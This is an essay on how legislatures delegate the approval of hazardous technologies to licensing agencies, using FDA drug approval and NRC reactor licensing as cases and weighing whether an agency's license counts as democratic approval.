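# Agency Licensing as Delegated Democratic Approval of Hazardous Technologies

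## How legislatures approve hazardous technologies through licensing agencies

In agency licensing, a legislature bans a class of dangerous products or activities and lets a government agency grant exceptions, called licenses, one at a time. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power reactors. Congress wrote the statutes under which both agencies work, but it delegated to them the power to make binding decisions on individual cases. It does not vote on whether a particular blood-pressure pill may go on sale or whether a particular town should have a reactor nearby. Since 2023, some members of Congress have proposed the same kind of licensing for the most capable artificial intelligence models. The public lives with the results of agencies' licensing decisions without voting on them, and scholars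 and politicians disagree about whether an agency's license counts as democratic approval.

A patient can decline a drug after hearing about its dangers, but a reactor's neighbors cannot individually opt out of the risk of a meltdown, and requiring all of them to agree would let any one of them stop the plant. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, since some of its effects come to light only once people are living with it. He rejects individual informed consent as the test for such experiments because nobody could identify everyone affected, each person would hold a veto "however large the benefits to society", and the information that consent requires may not exist yet. He proposes collective consent instead, through approval by "democratically legitimized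 bodies". He concedes that a majority might then sacrifice a few people for the common good, so he adds that those exposed should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, that vulnerable people should have extra protection, and that hazards and benefits should be distributed fairly. An elected legislature is clearly a democratically legitimized body, but it is much less clear that an agency is one when it acts decades later under a statute that few of the people exposed have read.

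This argument fits reactors better than drugs. Most of a drug's risk falls on the person who takes it, so one patient can refuse it without stopping others from taking it. The case for licensing drugs is instead that patients cannot tell from the bottle whether a drug works or how it affects the liver. A drug license therefore comes before individual consent, and when the FDA refuses one, it prevents some patients from taking a drug they would have chosen.

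### What separates licensing from other controls

Legislatures have other tools for dealing with a hazard. They can ban it, as Congress did in 1958 with the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive that causes cancer, according to *Part III*, a chapter of the FDA's official history. Officials had to find out whether an additive was carcinogenic, but they had nothing to weigh afterwards. At the other extreme, legislatures can require only notification. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who starts distributing animal feed that contains certain veterinary drugs must give the government a name and a place of business, but need not wait for an answer. General safety rules, such as manufacturing standards for drug factories, bind a whole trade without requiring anyone to ask permission for a particular product. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court orders a company to pay the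 people it has harmed, which is little help if the harm exceeds the company's assets.

Unlike all of these, licensing requires an official to approve a specific product before it reaches the public, and it puts the burden of proof on the applicant. This delays good products as well as bad ones.

A licensing statute has six working parts. The table below lists them for drugs, from section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, and for reactors, from the NRC's compilation of the Atomic Energy Act.

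| Part | Drugs | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Nobody may ship a new drug in interstate commerce without an effective approval | Nobody may possess or use a reactor without a license from the Commission |
| Approval standard | Adequate tests show that the drug is safe under the conditions on its label, and "substantial evidence" shows that it has the claimed effect | The applicant will observe the Commission's safety standards, and the license would not be "inimical" to national security or public health and safety |
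| Deciding body | The Secretary of Health and Human Services, acting through the FDA | The five-member Commission |
| Procedure | A decision is due 180 days after filing, and the applicant can have a hearing before a refusal | Staff review and a mandatory public hearing precede a construction permit; anyone whose interest may be affected can request a hearing and join as a party |
| Appeal | The applicant can take a refusal or withdrawal to a federal court of appeals within 60 days | Federal courts can review final licensing orders |
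| Power to revoke | The Secretary withdraws approval when new evidence undermines safety or effectiveness, and can suspend it at once for an "imminent hazard" | The Commission can revoke for false statements, for violations, or for facts that would have justified refusing the license |

Both statutes require the agency to approve applications that meet the legal standard, as well as to refuse those that don't. If the Secretary finds that none of the listed grounds for refusal applies, he must approve the drug. Once the Commission finds that a plant conforms to its application and to the law, and nobody shows good cause against the license, the Commission "shall thereupon issue a license". Officials therefore cannot lawfully keep a product off the market simply because they dislike it. They can use their judgment only in applying the approval standard, but the standard can give them wide discretion.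 The reactor test, for example, depends on what would be inimical to the public "in the opinion of the Commission".

The statutes also differ over who gets a hearing. Congress gave a reactor's neighbors the right to request a hearing and take part in it. In the drug statute, it gave the hearing and the appeal to the applicant. A patient who thinks the FDA has approved a drug that is too dangerous has no matching appeal under that statute.

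### Drugs: from a right to object to a duty to decide

Before 1938, American companies could sell a new medicine without anyone's permission. In 1937, the Massengill company sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide that killed people who took it. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company had described the ingredients accurately, and its only offense was calling the product an elixir, a term reserved for drugs containing ethanol. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

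The 1938 system was only partly a licensing system, because a drug could go on sale without an official's approval. A manufacturer filed an application, which took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, according to *Part II*, an FDA anniversary poster. If a reviewer was busy or undecided, the drug went on sale. Manufacturers had filed about 13,000 applications by 1962. They also routinely sent new medicines to doctors and asked them to try them on patients, according to *50 Years*, an article by Pat Clarke for the FDA's website.

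One of those applications concerned thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad widely prescribed for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it when the application reached Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA. Clarke writes that Kelsey refused to approve the drug. More exactly, according to Global Health NOW, she distrusted the safety data and kept asking for more until the William S. Merrell Company withdrew its application in late 1961. By then doctors had connected thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Kelsey's persistence had kept it off the US market under a system that approved drugs by default if the FDA did not act.

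Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for stricter drug laws for two years with little success. After The Washington Post reported Kelsey's role, both houses of Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962. The amendments ended automatic approval. A new drug now needed an affirmative decision by the FDA, which had 180 days to evaluate an application. The amendments also required proof that a drug works. This requirement has shaped drug development ever since, though it had little to do with thalidomide, which Kelsey had held back on safety grounds under the old law.

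Congress required "substantial evidence", which it defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including trials in patients, from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug will have the effect its label claims. Legislators deliberately made the test depend on expert judgment. Congress later amended the law to let the Secretary accept a single adequate trial together with confirmatory evidence where the science supports it.

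Congress also ordered the FDA to review whether every drug introduced since 1938 worked, which was an early test of the agency's power to revoke approvals. In a 1973 case, the U.S. Supreme Court described one such review, of a group of products containing citrus bioflavonoids that were sold to treat fragile blood vessels. Panels of outside scientists found no proof that the products were effective for any medical use, and the FDA gave notice that it proposed to withdraw their approvals. The manufacturer, which had submitted no evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, went to court to claim an exemption.

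The FDA now reviews a new drug twice, before it is tested in people and before it is sold. After laboratory and animal tests, the company files an investigational new drug application, and it may begin testing in people 30 days later unless the FDA orders a hold. This first review keeps the 1938 default that a company may proceed unless the agency objects, although the 1962 law also requires each volunteer's informed consent. Trials usually run in three phases, starting with a small group to test whether people tolerate the drug and ending with large comparisons to test whether it helps. The company can ask the FDA to agree in writing on the design and size of the main trials. Once testing has begun, the agency can depart from that agreement without the company's consent only if the director of the reviewing division identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging safety or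 effectiveness.

The second step is the application for approval, which contains full reports of the investigations, the drug's ingredients and composition, the manufacturing methods, and the proposed label. FDA reviewers check these against the grounds for refusal, which include inadequate safety tests, results that fail to show safety, poor manufacturing controls, a lack of substantial evidence of effect, and a misleading label. Within 180 days, or a longer period agreed with the company, the agency approves the drug or offers the company a hearing. Congress has added faster routes for drugs that treat serious illnesses, including accelerated approval based on early signs of benefit.

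Approval covers the uses on the label. The company must keep records and report to the agency, and the Secretary must withdraw approval if later experience shows the drug to be unsafe. Withdrawal ordinarily requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing. If the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary can suspend approval and hold the hearing afterwards. Congress forbade the Secretary to delegate this power to suspend.

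### Reactors: from application to operating license

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The original text, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 703* (1954), had sections on license applications, construction permits, revocation, hearings and judicial review. It gave licensing power to the Atomic Energy Commission, which also had the job of promoting nuclear energy. Congress abolished that commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 and gave its licensing work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

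The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the classic two-step route to a license, in which a company gets a construction permit and then an operating license. The company submits a safety analysis report covering the design, the site, a range of hypothetical accidents, and the features that would prevent them or limit their effects. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review and hold a public meeting near the site. They then examine matters such as earthquakes and flooding, the surrounding population, the plant's expected behavior in an accident, the company's competence to run it, and the emergency plans. They publish their conclusions in a safety evaluation report. Meanwhile, they draft an environmental impact statement, take comments from the public and other agencies, and respond to them in the final version.

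The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a separate group of experts, has traditionally reviewed each application and advised the Commission in writing. In November 2025, for instance, the committee reported on the safety of TerraPower's plan to build a Natrium reactor, a new design, in Kemmerer, Wyoming. A public hearing must also take place before a construction permit is issued. The backgrounder describes a three-member board, with a lawyer as chair and two technically qualified members. Members of the public can submit statements to the board or petition to intervene as full parties.

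When the design is final, the company applies for a license to operate the plant. The NRC's staff and advisory committee review the plant again, but this time the NRC must hold a hearing only if someone whose interest may be affected asks for one. The license lasts for up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it.

In 1989 the NRC added a one-step alternative, the combined license, which authorizes construction and sets out the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. Companies can also have a site or a standard design approved ahead of time. This benefits them considerably because nobody can reopen the settled issues at the licensing stage. However, the best time for neighbors to object may come years before anyone proposes to build a particular plant near them. The NRC announces the plant's intended start at least 180 days before the operator loads fuel. To get a hearing at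 that point, an objector must make an initial showing that the plant has failed or will fail its acceptance criteria, and that this would endanger the public.

The NRC is now changing much of this sequence under an executive order of May 2025 and, in part, under the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 statute meant to speed up new reactors. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), hearings on disputed issues will start as soon as practicable after the agency admits an objection, instead of waiting for the staff to finish its technical review. The NRC wants to complete most of them in about a year. Opponents will be able to argue earlier, but with less of the staff's analysis available. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes another rule, which the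 agency announced in November 2026, that confines the advisory committee to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The NRC has also made it easier for applicants to rely on earlier authorizations of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. In July, Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reported a still larger proposal, which runs to 553 pages.

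The hearing rule does not change the standard for granting a license. But a reactor's neighbors encounter the licensing system through its meetings, comment periods and hearings, and an agency can change much of this procedure without a new vote in Congress.

### Measuring a risk and accepting it

When an agency licenses a technology, it decides both how large the risk is and whether the risk is acceptable. These questions are easy to confuse, but the second requires a value judgment, because acceptable risk is the level of remaining danger that someone judges tolerable. Suppose a trial shows that, among 10,000 patients, a new blood thinner prevents 40 strokes and causes 8 fatal bleeds. Statisticians can dispute those figures and improve them with more data, but the data can't establish that preventing 40 strokes is worth 8 deaths. Similarly, engineers can estimate the yearly chance that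 a reactor core will melt, but their estimate can't establish that the chance is low enough for the people who live downwind.

The statutes use the same words to cover how dangerous a technology is and how much danger is tolerable. A drug must be "safe", and the Atomic Energy Act refers to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", but Congress attached no number to either phrase. It has told the Secretary of Health and Human Services to use a structured framework for weighing a drug's benefits against its risks, but added that the framework does not change the criteria for approval. In practice, the agencies decide case by case how much danger is tolerable, while appearing to make a finding of fact. Congress can make this decision itself, as it did in the Delaney Clause, which set the acceptable level of cancer-causing additives at zero.

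Even deciding how much evidence to require involves a value judgment, because requiring more proof reduces one kind of mistake and increases another. Regulators can approve a product that does more harm than good, or they can reject or delay one that would do more good than harm. By the usual statistical convention, a drug that does nothing has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in a single trial. If the FDA requires two independent trials, the chance of passing both drops to about 1 in 1,600. But if each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works, requiring two successes raises the share of effective drugs that fail from 10 percent to 19 percent. The right balance depends on how bad it is to sell a useless drug and how bad it is to withhold a useful one, and patients with a mild rash will reasonably judge that differently from patients with a fatal cancer.

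We may have no reliable estimate of the risks and benefits of a really new technology. Van de Poel therefore requires only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit, rather than a favorable ratio of benefits to risks. Somebody must then accept an unmeasured danger on behalf of everyone else.

People who disagree about whether a license is democratic approval mostly disagree about who should accept the risk. Some say Congress already accepted it by writing the approval standard, and the agency merely carries out that decision. Others say the agency makes the judgment itself, but does so democratically as long as its officials know the subject, explain themselves in public and let outsiders take part. Critics of delegation answer that only legislators may decide how much danger the public must live with, and that Congress hasn't decided this when it writes a phrase like "adequate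 protection". Still others would give the choice to the people who would be harmed if the technology failed, whether or not they use it, such as a dying patient who wants an unproven drug or the residents of a town where a company wants to build a hazardous facility.

Much of the dispute is about whether Congress decides anything when it sets a broad standard. Those who see the agency as Congress's instrument must hold that it does, and critics of delegation deny it. For those who rely on public reasons and participation, the argument depends heavily on whether a hearing can change the outcome or only delay it. Anyone who would leave the decision to the people who bear the risk must explain how a town of thousands can consent without either giving each resident a veto or letting the majority overrule the rest. That problem led from individual consent to collective approval.

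## The view that a license carries out the legislature's decision

The most familiar defense of licensing traces each license back to an election. Voters elect members of Congress, Congress passes a statute that forbids reactors without a license and sets the test for granting one, and the NRC applies that test to a particular plant. The license gets its authority from the statute, much as a tax bill does. Nobody votes on what a given household owes, but the household owes it because elected legislators set the rates and an official calculated the amount. This defense also offers a way around the problem of getting everyone's consent in a town of thousands. A neighbor who dislikes the plant never agreed to it, but she could vote for the legislature that set the terms, and they bind her as any law binds the people who opposed it.

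This view fits well with the agencies' duty to approve any application that meets the legal standard, since an official who can't act on his own preferences seems to be carrying out another body's decision.

The political scientist Mathew McCubbins traces the underlying idea to social contract theory, in which the consent of the governed, expressed through an elected legislature, is the only legitimate basis for government coercion. Followers of Thomas Jefferson concluded that Congress should write concrete, specific statutes, because they thought an administrator with wide latitude to interpret the law was in effect making it. The premise that gives a license its authority therefore also limits how much an agency may decide, since an official who has to choose more for himself has a weaker claim to be applying a choice that Congress made.

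### The agency as a transmission belt

In a 1975 article, "The Reformation of American Administrative Law", the law professor Richard Stewart described the agency in this traditional picture as a "transmission belt" that carries the legislature's directives to particular cases and adds nothing of its own. Stewart thought broad statutes had already undermined this picture, and his article was about what the courts were putting in its place.

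*A Civic Republican Justification for the Bureaucratic State* (Seidenfeld, 1992) describes how the "transmission belt" model of agency action is supposed to work. The statute dictates the right decision for any given set of facts, so officials exercise judgment only about the facts. The agency follows procedures that establish the facts accurately, so that it does not misapply the legislature's policy, and courts strike down decisions that depart from that policy.

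Some statutes, such as the Delaney Clause on food additives, come close to this. But Seidenfeld shows that even a clear instruction may not bind an agency in practice. In 1970, Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to keep toxic substances in workplaces at the lowest feasible levels. Strict enforcement would often have cost a great deal for a small gain in health, so for many substances the agency never began setting a standard. It changed the policy by choosing which substances to regulate. A licensing agency has less room to do this, because applicants bring the cases and the law requires an answer, but it still chooses how much evidence to demand and how quickly to work.

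The simple version also leaves out delegation within the agency. Congress usually grants power to the head of an agency or department, but *Subdelegating Powers* (2017) points out that agency heads pass much of it down, so career staff with job protection often make decisions that Congress assigned to their superiors. Congress evidently expects this, since it specifically forbade the Secretary to delegate the power to suspend a drug's approval for an imminent hazard.

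A more radical objection is that the public may have no will for the legislature to carry out. Jackson (2024), in *Administration as Democratic Trustee Representation*, argues that the transmission belt depends on four fictions: that the people have a will, that Congress reproduces it, that statutes record it accurately, and that officials apply it straightforwardly. Voters often choose by party, know little about most proposals, and answer surveys differently when the questions are reworded. Probably few voters in the 1950s, if any, had a view on how often reactor accidents could be tolerated.

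This is persuasive against anyone who claims that a license expresses what the public wants, but a defender of the chain need not claim that. She can say that a statute binds people because legislators they could vote out enacted it by a fair procedure, whether or not it reflected a popular will. The fourth of Jackson's fictions therefore matters most for licensing, because an agency can act on the authority of Congress's decision only if Congress made one.

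### How little guidance the courts require

American courts hold that Congress has decided enough to delegate the rest if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the delegate to follow. Chief Justice William Howard Taft set out this test in *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), in which an importer of barium dioxide challenged a tariff that President Calvin Coolidge had raised from four cents a pound to six. Congress had authorized the president to adjust duties by up to half to equalize production costs at home and in the main competing country. The Supreme Court upheld the law.

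The tariff law was close to a transmission belt. Officials measured the two costs of production and subtracted one from the other to get the duty, and the statute capped the change. Later courts accepted much less specific instructions. David Arkush, a legal scholar, notes that the test came to require only that Congress make clear its general policy, the agency that will apply it, and the boundaries of the agency's authority. In practice, he writes, the test authorizes virtually every delegation. A phrase such as "adequate protection" passes easily, although it gives officials no formula for calculating a number. A finding that a delegation is lawful therefore does not show that Congress chose the result.

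### Delegation as a decision in its own right

A stronger version of the view drops the transmission belt model and accepts that agencies make political choices. It treats the legislature's choice to let them do so as the democratic decision. In *Prodelegation: Why Administrators Should Make Political Decisions* (1985), the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that legislators who pass a broad statute make an important decision, that the country is better off acting now, with the details unsettled, than keeping the law as it is. Voters can judge them for that as for any other vote. Mashaw added that voters also elect the president, who appoints the people who will fill in the details.

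Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine*, argue that under the Constitution a statutory grant of authority never delegates legislative power. Many lawyers believe that the Constitution forbids Congress to delegate that power, and they disagree about when a vague statute does so. In Posner and Vermeule's view, an agency that acts within the terms of a statute is executing the law, however broad those terms are, and Congress keeps all of its own power, including the power to repeal the grant. Voters who dislike the arrangement can blame the legislators who voted for it.

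A published reply, *Reports of the Nondelegation Doctrine's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, sets out the conventional reading of the philosopher John Locke, which Posner and Vermeule reject. On this reading, legislative power is the power to make rules for society, and the people delegated it to their legislature without permission to delegate it further. On this reading, an agency that writes rules under a vague statute is using power it was never entitled to hold, even if Congress can take that power back. The two sides therefore disagree about what legislative power is, as well as how much of it Congress gives away.

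Mashaw thinks voters can hold legislators responsible for a broad statute more easily than for a detailed one, because most people can tell where a senator stands from a vote to "protect the public health" but learn little from a vote on a technical limit. Schuck (1999), in *Delegation and Democracy*, agrees with nearly everything else in Mashaw's case but calls this claim implausible as a general matter. Schuck's doubt seems right for hazardous technologies. Almost every legislator favors safe drugs and adequate protection from radiation, so a vote for those words does little to distinguish one candidate from another. Disagreement begins when someone has to say how much danger those words allow.

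Schuck's own, better argument is that how much to delegate, and to whom, is itself a basic policy choice, which Congress makes deliberately. Committees, the White House, regulated companies and public interest groups fight over how specific a bill should be because they expect its specificity to determine how the law will work. Schuck also thinks society has become so complex that legislators struggle to predict the consequences of their choices, which may be a reason to delegate more. On this account, when Congress wrote "adequate protection", it made a considered decision to let someone else settle the details later.

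### How much of the reactor decision Congress made

Reactor safety is a good test of this view because the NRC eventually put numbers on a risk that Congress had described only in words. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official history published in 2025, Congress left the Atomic Energy Commission to give "adequate protection" a practical meaning. In 1956 the Commission told Congress that designers should reduce the probability of accidents to "an acceptable minimum". It didn't say what that minimum was, and could hardly have done so, because nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. Until then, officials licensed plants by assuming severe hypothetical accidents and requiring several layers of defense against them, which meant accepting some remaining risk on the public's behalf without knowing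 its size.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which part of a reactor core in Pennsylvania melted, a presidential commission urged the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC held workshops, took public comments and tried out a draft for two years. In August 1986 it adopted two numerical objectives. Prompt deaths from reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk that an average person living near a plant will die in an accident, and later cancers caused by the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the area population's risk of fatal cancer.

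The NRC converted these percentages into probabilities using background rates of about 5 accidental deaths a year per 10,000 Americans and about 2 cancer deaths a year per 1,000. Multiplying each rate by 0.001 gives the one-year limit, and multiplying that by 40 gives the total over an original license term.

| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk per year | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
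| Added risk allowed per year | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Added risk over 40 years | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 12,500 |
| People counted | Those within 1 mile of the site boundary | Those within 10 miles of the site |

These risks are small for any one person, but the objectives limit the average risk to individuals, however many people are exposed. The cancer objective allows an expected 0.8 deaths over 40 years if 10,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, and 40 deaths if 500,000 people do. A limit on total deaths would have treated the two sites very differently, and the phrase "adequate protection" doesn't favor either approach.

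The NRC's history records several other choices of this kind. The 1982 draft averaged cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, and the final version used 10. Since exposure falls with distance, the wider circle would have lowered the average and made the objective easier to meet. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the most exposed neighbor's risk of death. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, which he compared to the risks people accept in routine living, along with a much stricter target for designers. These proposals count different people and different deaths, so they aren't strictly comparable, but Starr's upper bound was 50 times the NRC's figure for cancer. The NRC justified 0.1 percent as low enough that people near a plant would have "no special concern" about it, which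 is a judgment about what the neighbors would mind. The agency's own history describes setting such criteria as a "predominantly social and political task".

The objectives have limited legal force. The 1986 document was a policy statement, which NRC staff later said "was not a regulation". It did not replace the reactor rules, and it could not be the sole basis for a licensing decision, although information developed under it could count as one factor. In 1990 the Commission said that the goals were not for making specific licensing decisions at all. It called adequate protection a "case by case finding" about a particular plant and site, and saw no need to define it generally. It also said that the risk estimates were still too uncertain to use the numbers as licensing standards. In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it complies with the agency's regulations.

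The safety goals matter more once a plant has its license. Before requiring an improvement beyond adequate protection, the NRC must ordinarily find that the improvement would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. Staff usually use screening criteria derived from the safety goals to decide whether an increase is substantial. The goals can therefore affect the risk to people living near a plant, even though no applicant has to prove that its plant meets them.

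Congress decided that private companies could run reactors, that they would need a license, that protection must be adequate but not absolute, and who would judge whether it was adequate. It left open how much risk a neighbor should bear, whether to compare that risk with car crashes or coal plants, and whether a hazard to many people should face a stricter limit than the same hazard to a few. The NRC answered those questions for its safety goals but declined to let the answers define the statutory standard. An objective of 1 percent, ten times looser than the NRC's, would have fit the Act's wording about as well. The 1954 Act therefore does not support the view that a license simply carries out the legislature's decision. It is much easier to defend as a decision to let experts work out an answer that nobody could yet calculate, at least until 1975.

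Defenders of the chain can reply that Congress has arguably made the arrangement its own since then, by repeatedly renewing it while understanding how it works. Congress created the NRC in 1974 and gave it the same authority. In 1976, in answer to questions from Congress, the agency's advisory committee proposed a limit of one in a million per reactor per year on the chance of an accident about as deadly as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. Members therefore knew that reactor safety could be expressed as a number, and they did not change the law's wording. They have funded the NRC ever since, and when they amended the licensing laws, as in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, they again put no figure on adequate protection.

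The reply is strongest where legislators were considering a specific practice when they voted. It is weaker where it treats legislators' silence as approval, because changing the standard takes a new law. If most of the House wanted to cut the permitted cancer risk in half but the Senate or the president refused, the NRC's figure would survive, just as it would if every member of Congress approved of it. A vote for the NRC's budget is also ambiguous, since the member may only want somebody to inspect the reactors.

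## The view that expertise, public reasons and participation make agency decisions democratic

If Congress left the level of acceptable risk open, the statute alone cannot make a license democratic. Some defenders of agencies therefore point to what agency officials know, the reasons they must publish, and the outsiders they must hear. The law professor Christopher Havasy calls a defense "direct" if it rests on the agency's own relationship with citizens, and "derivative" if it traces the agency's authority to Congress, the president or the courts. *Relational Fairness in the Administrative State* (Havasy 2023) asks whether people who disagree with an agency's decision still have a moral duty to obey it, which they may lack even when the decision is lawful and popular.

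### An Alzheimer's drug before an advisory committee

An FDA advisory committee is a panel of outside specialists who question the company and the agency's reviewers in public, then vote on questions the agency has written. The FDA does not have to follow the votes. Since 2007, Congress has required the FDA to consult a committee before approving a drug with a new active ingredient, or to explain why it did not.

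On November 6, 2020, one of these committees considered aducanumab, an antibody that Biogen had developed for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped both of its large trials in March 2019, after an interim analysis predicted failure. It then analyzed a fuller set of data and found that in one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22 percent more slowly than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial, which had the same design, showed no benefit. Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in about four in ten patients on the high dose, usually without symptoms, and in one in ten on the placebo.

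At the meeting, Biogen argued that the successful trial was the more credible one. The FDA's clinical reviewers largely agreed, but its statistical reviewer said that the failed trial undercut the successful trial's results. Patients, relatives and advocacy groups spoke in an open session, and many urged approval. The FDA then asked the eleven voting members, mostly physicians and statisticians, whether the successful trial, viewed without the failed one, gave strong evidence that the drug worked. One said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. When the FDA asked whether that trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness in light of all the other data, ten said no and one was uncertain.

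The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, using accelerated approval. It reasoned that aducanumab clears amyloid plaques from the brain and that clearing them was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee about this route, and an FDA official had told members at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid as a substitute measure of effectiveness. Three committee members resigned in protest.

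### What experts can settle

James Landis, who had served on two federal regulatory commissions, made the classic case for expertise in lectures at Yale in 1938. *Delegating for Trust* (Stiglitz 2018) recounts his view that a government of only three branches could not cope with modern problems, because regulating an industry required detailed knowledge of how it worked and the ability to change the rules as conditions changed. The law article *Delegation to Nonexperts* makes the same argument about drugs: nobody expects legislators to spend years learning pharmacology before they pass a law on drug safety. Few members of Congress could have judged whether differences in dosing explained why Biogen's two trials disagreed.

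This is a good reason to consult experts, but it doesn't show that they should have the last word. Congress could keep the FDA's scientists as advisers and vote on drugs itself. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone points out that politicians write very detailed tax laws and can hire consultants when they need them. Expertise also gives someone who disagrees with a decision little reason to obey it. Havasy argues that it can justify the decision to her only on paternalistic grounds, by claiming that officials know what is good for her.

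Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, makes a more democratic version of the argument. He writes that elected politicians can transfer their powers to an unelected body but not their legitimacy, so the body has to earn its own. It can do so if its task is narrow enough for the public to judge it by results, and if it follows open procedures and explains its decisions. When a decision has serious effects outside that task, and values conflict, elected politicians should resolve the conflict openly, by a procedure that is neither too easy nor too difficult. In Majone's example, if the German Cartel Office blocks a merger, the companies can ask the economics minister to allow it for the good of the whole economy, but the minister must first get the opinion of a separate Monopoly Commission. Ministers rarely overrule the office.

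The FDA and the NRC have fairly narrow tasks, but their results are hard to judge. If 100 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a core melt every year, the chance of getting through 20 years without a melt is about 82 percent. If careless licensing doubled the risk, the chance would still be about 67 percent, so voters could learn very little about the agency's performance from two decades without a melt. Evidence about drugs usually comes sooner, but not always. The FDA required Biogen to run another trial of aducanumab to confirm that it helped patients, and Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 without finishing the trial.

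Majone's other condition raises a more serious problem because he treats conflicts of value as side effects of otherwise technical work, as when an environmental rule puts many people out of work. Licensing decisions themselves involve such conflicts, because someone has to decide how much bleeding in the brain is acceptable for a difference of 0.39 points, and neurologists have no special authority on that question. If elected politicians had to resolve every such conflict, they would have to decide every difficult application.

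### Reasons that outsiders can contest

Many defenders of agencies now put more weight on an agency's duty to explain its decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets the general rules for federal agencies, a court can set aside a decision as arbitrary if the agency has not justified it. Congress has no such duty when it legislates, so a senator can vote against a bill because a donor dislikes it without having to justify the vote in court.

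Jerry Mashaw, who had earlier defended broad statutes by arguing that voters can judge legislators for passing them, later made this contrast central to his work. His article *Reasoned Administration* compares American law with the European Union's right to "good administration" and argues that the most basic function of giving reasons is to create democratic government. His later book, *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy*, goes further and argues that reasoned administration is truer to democratic values than lawmaking by courts or legislatures. The idea is that an official who owes people an explanation treats them as equals whose agreement matters, even when she decides against them.

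Staszewski (2009), in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, proposes that a policy is democratically legitimate to the extent that officials support it with public-regarding reasons, which free and equal citizens with very different interests could reasonably accept. Under this test, an agency could not justify approving a drug on the ground that Biogen has spent a great deal on it. It could argue that patients with a fatal disease may reasonably accept more uncertainty, even though many people would weigh the uncertainty differently. The test therefore excludes private favors but does not determine which of two defensible levels of risk an agency should choose.

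Stiglitz explains why legislators themselves might want agencies to work under these constraints. The legal scholar John Hart Ely had asked why Congress, if it delegates because it lacks expertise, doesn't just hire more experts. Stiglitz answers that Congress mainly lacks voters' trust. Voters can't see why a legislator chose a particular rule, and they suspect that special interests paid for it. Congress can't easily fix this by promising to behave, because courts don't regularly review the reasoning of an equal branch of government as they do an agency's. Delegating the decision to an agency therefore gives voters more reason to trust the result and protects legislators from suspicion at the next election.

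This argument fits drugs well. If Congress voted on each medicine, every company with a pending application would have a reason to fund campaigns, and patients would wonder whether a drug had been approved on its merits. But the argument depends on the procedures working, as Stiglitz accepts, and on what "democratic" means. He uses the word for decisions that respond to voters' interests and preferences, and concedes that anyone who reserves it for decisions by elected officials will find little to like in bureaucrats. Critics of delegation use it in roughly that second sense, so Stiglitz gives them more reason to distrust Congress than to regard an agency's choice as the people's own.

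In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), the philosopher Henry Richardson argues that agencies should be allowed to reason about goals as well as the best means to goals set by Congress. He says officials often have to work out the goals themselves, because people discover what they want from a policy partly by learning what they would have to give up for it. "Adequate protection" is a goal of this kind. When the NRC consulted the public on its 0.1 percent objectives, it was reasoning openly about how safe a reactor should be. Richardson wants this kind of deliberation because he fears domination, which he understands as subjection to someone else's arbitrary power. Officials have less of that power when they must defend their goals as well as their calculations.

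Officials may decide first and write the public reasons afterwards. *Minimally Democratic Administrative Law* (Mathews 2016) reports the complaint that agency lawyers supply whatever justifications they expect to satisfy a court, which may have little to do with why the agency acted. Courts make this easier because they judge the reasons an agency stated when it acted and ordinarily do not ask what its officials were thinking. Mathews also cites psychologists who think human reasoning evolved more to persuade others than to find the truth. If they are right, even sincere officials will be better at defending their choice than at noticing its flaws.

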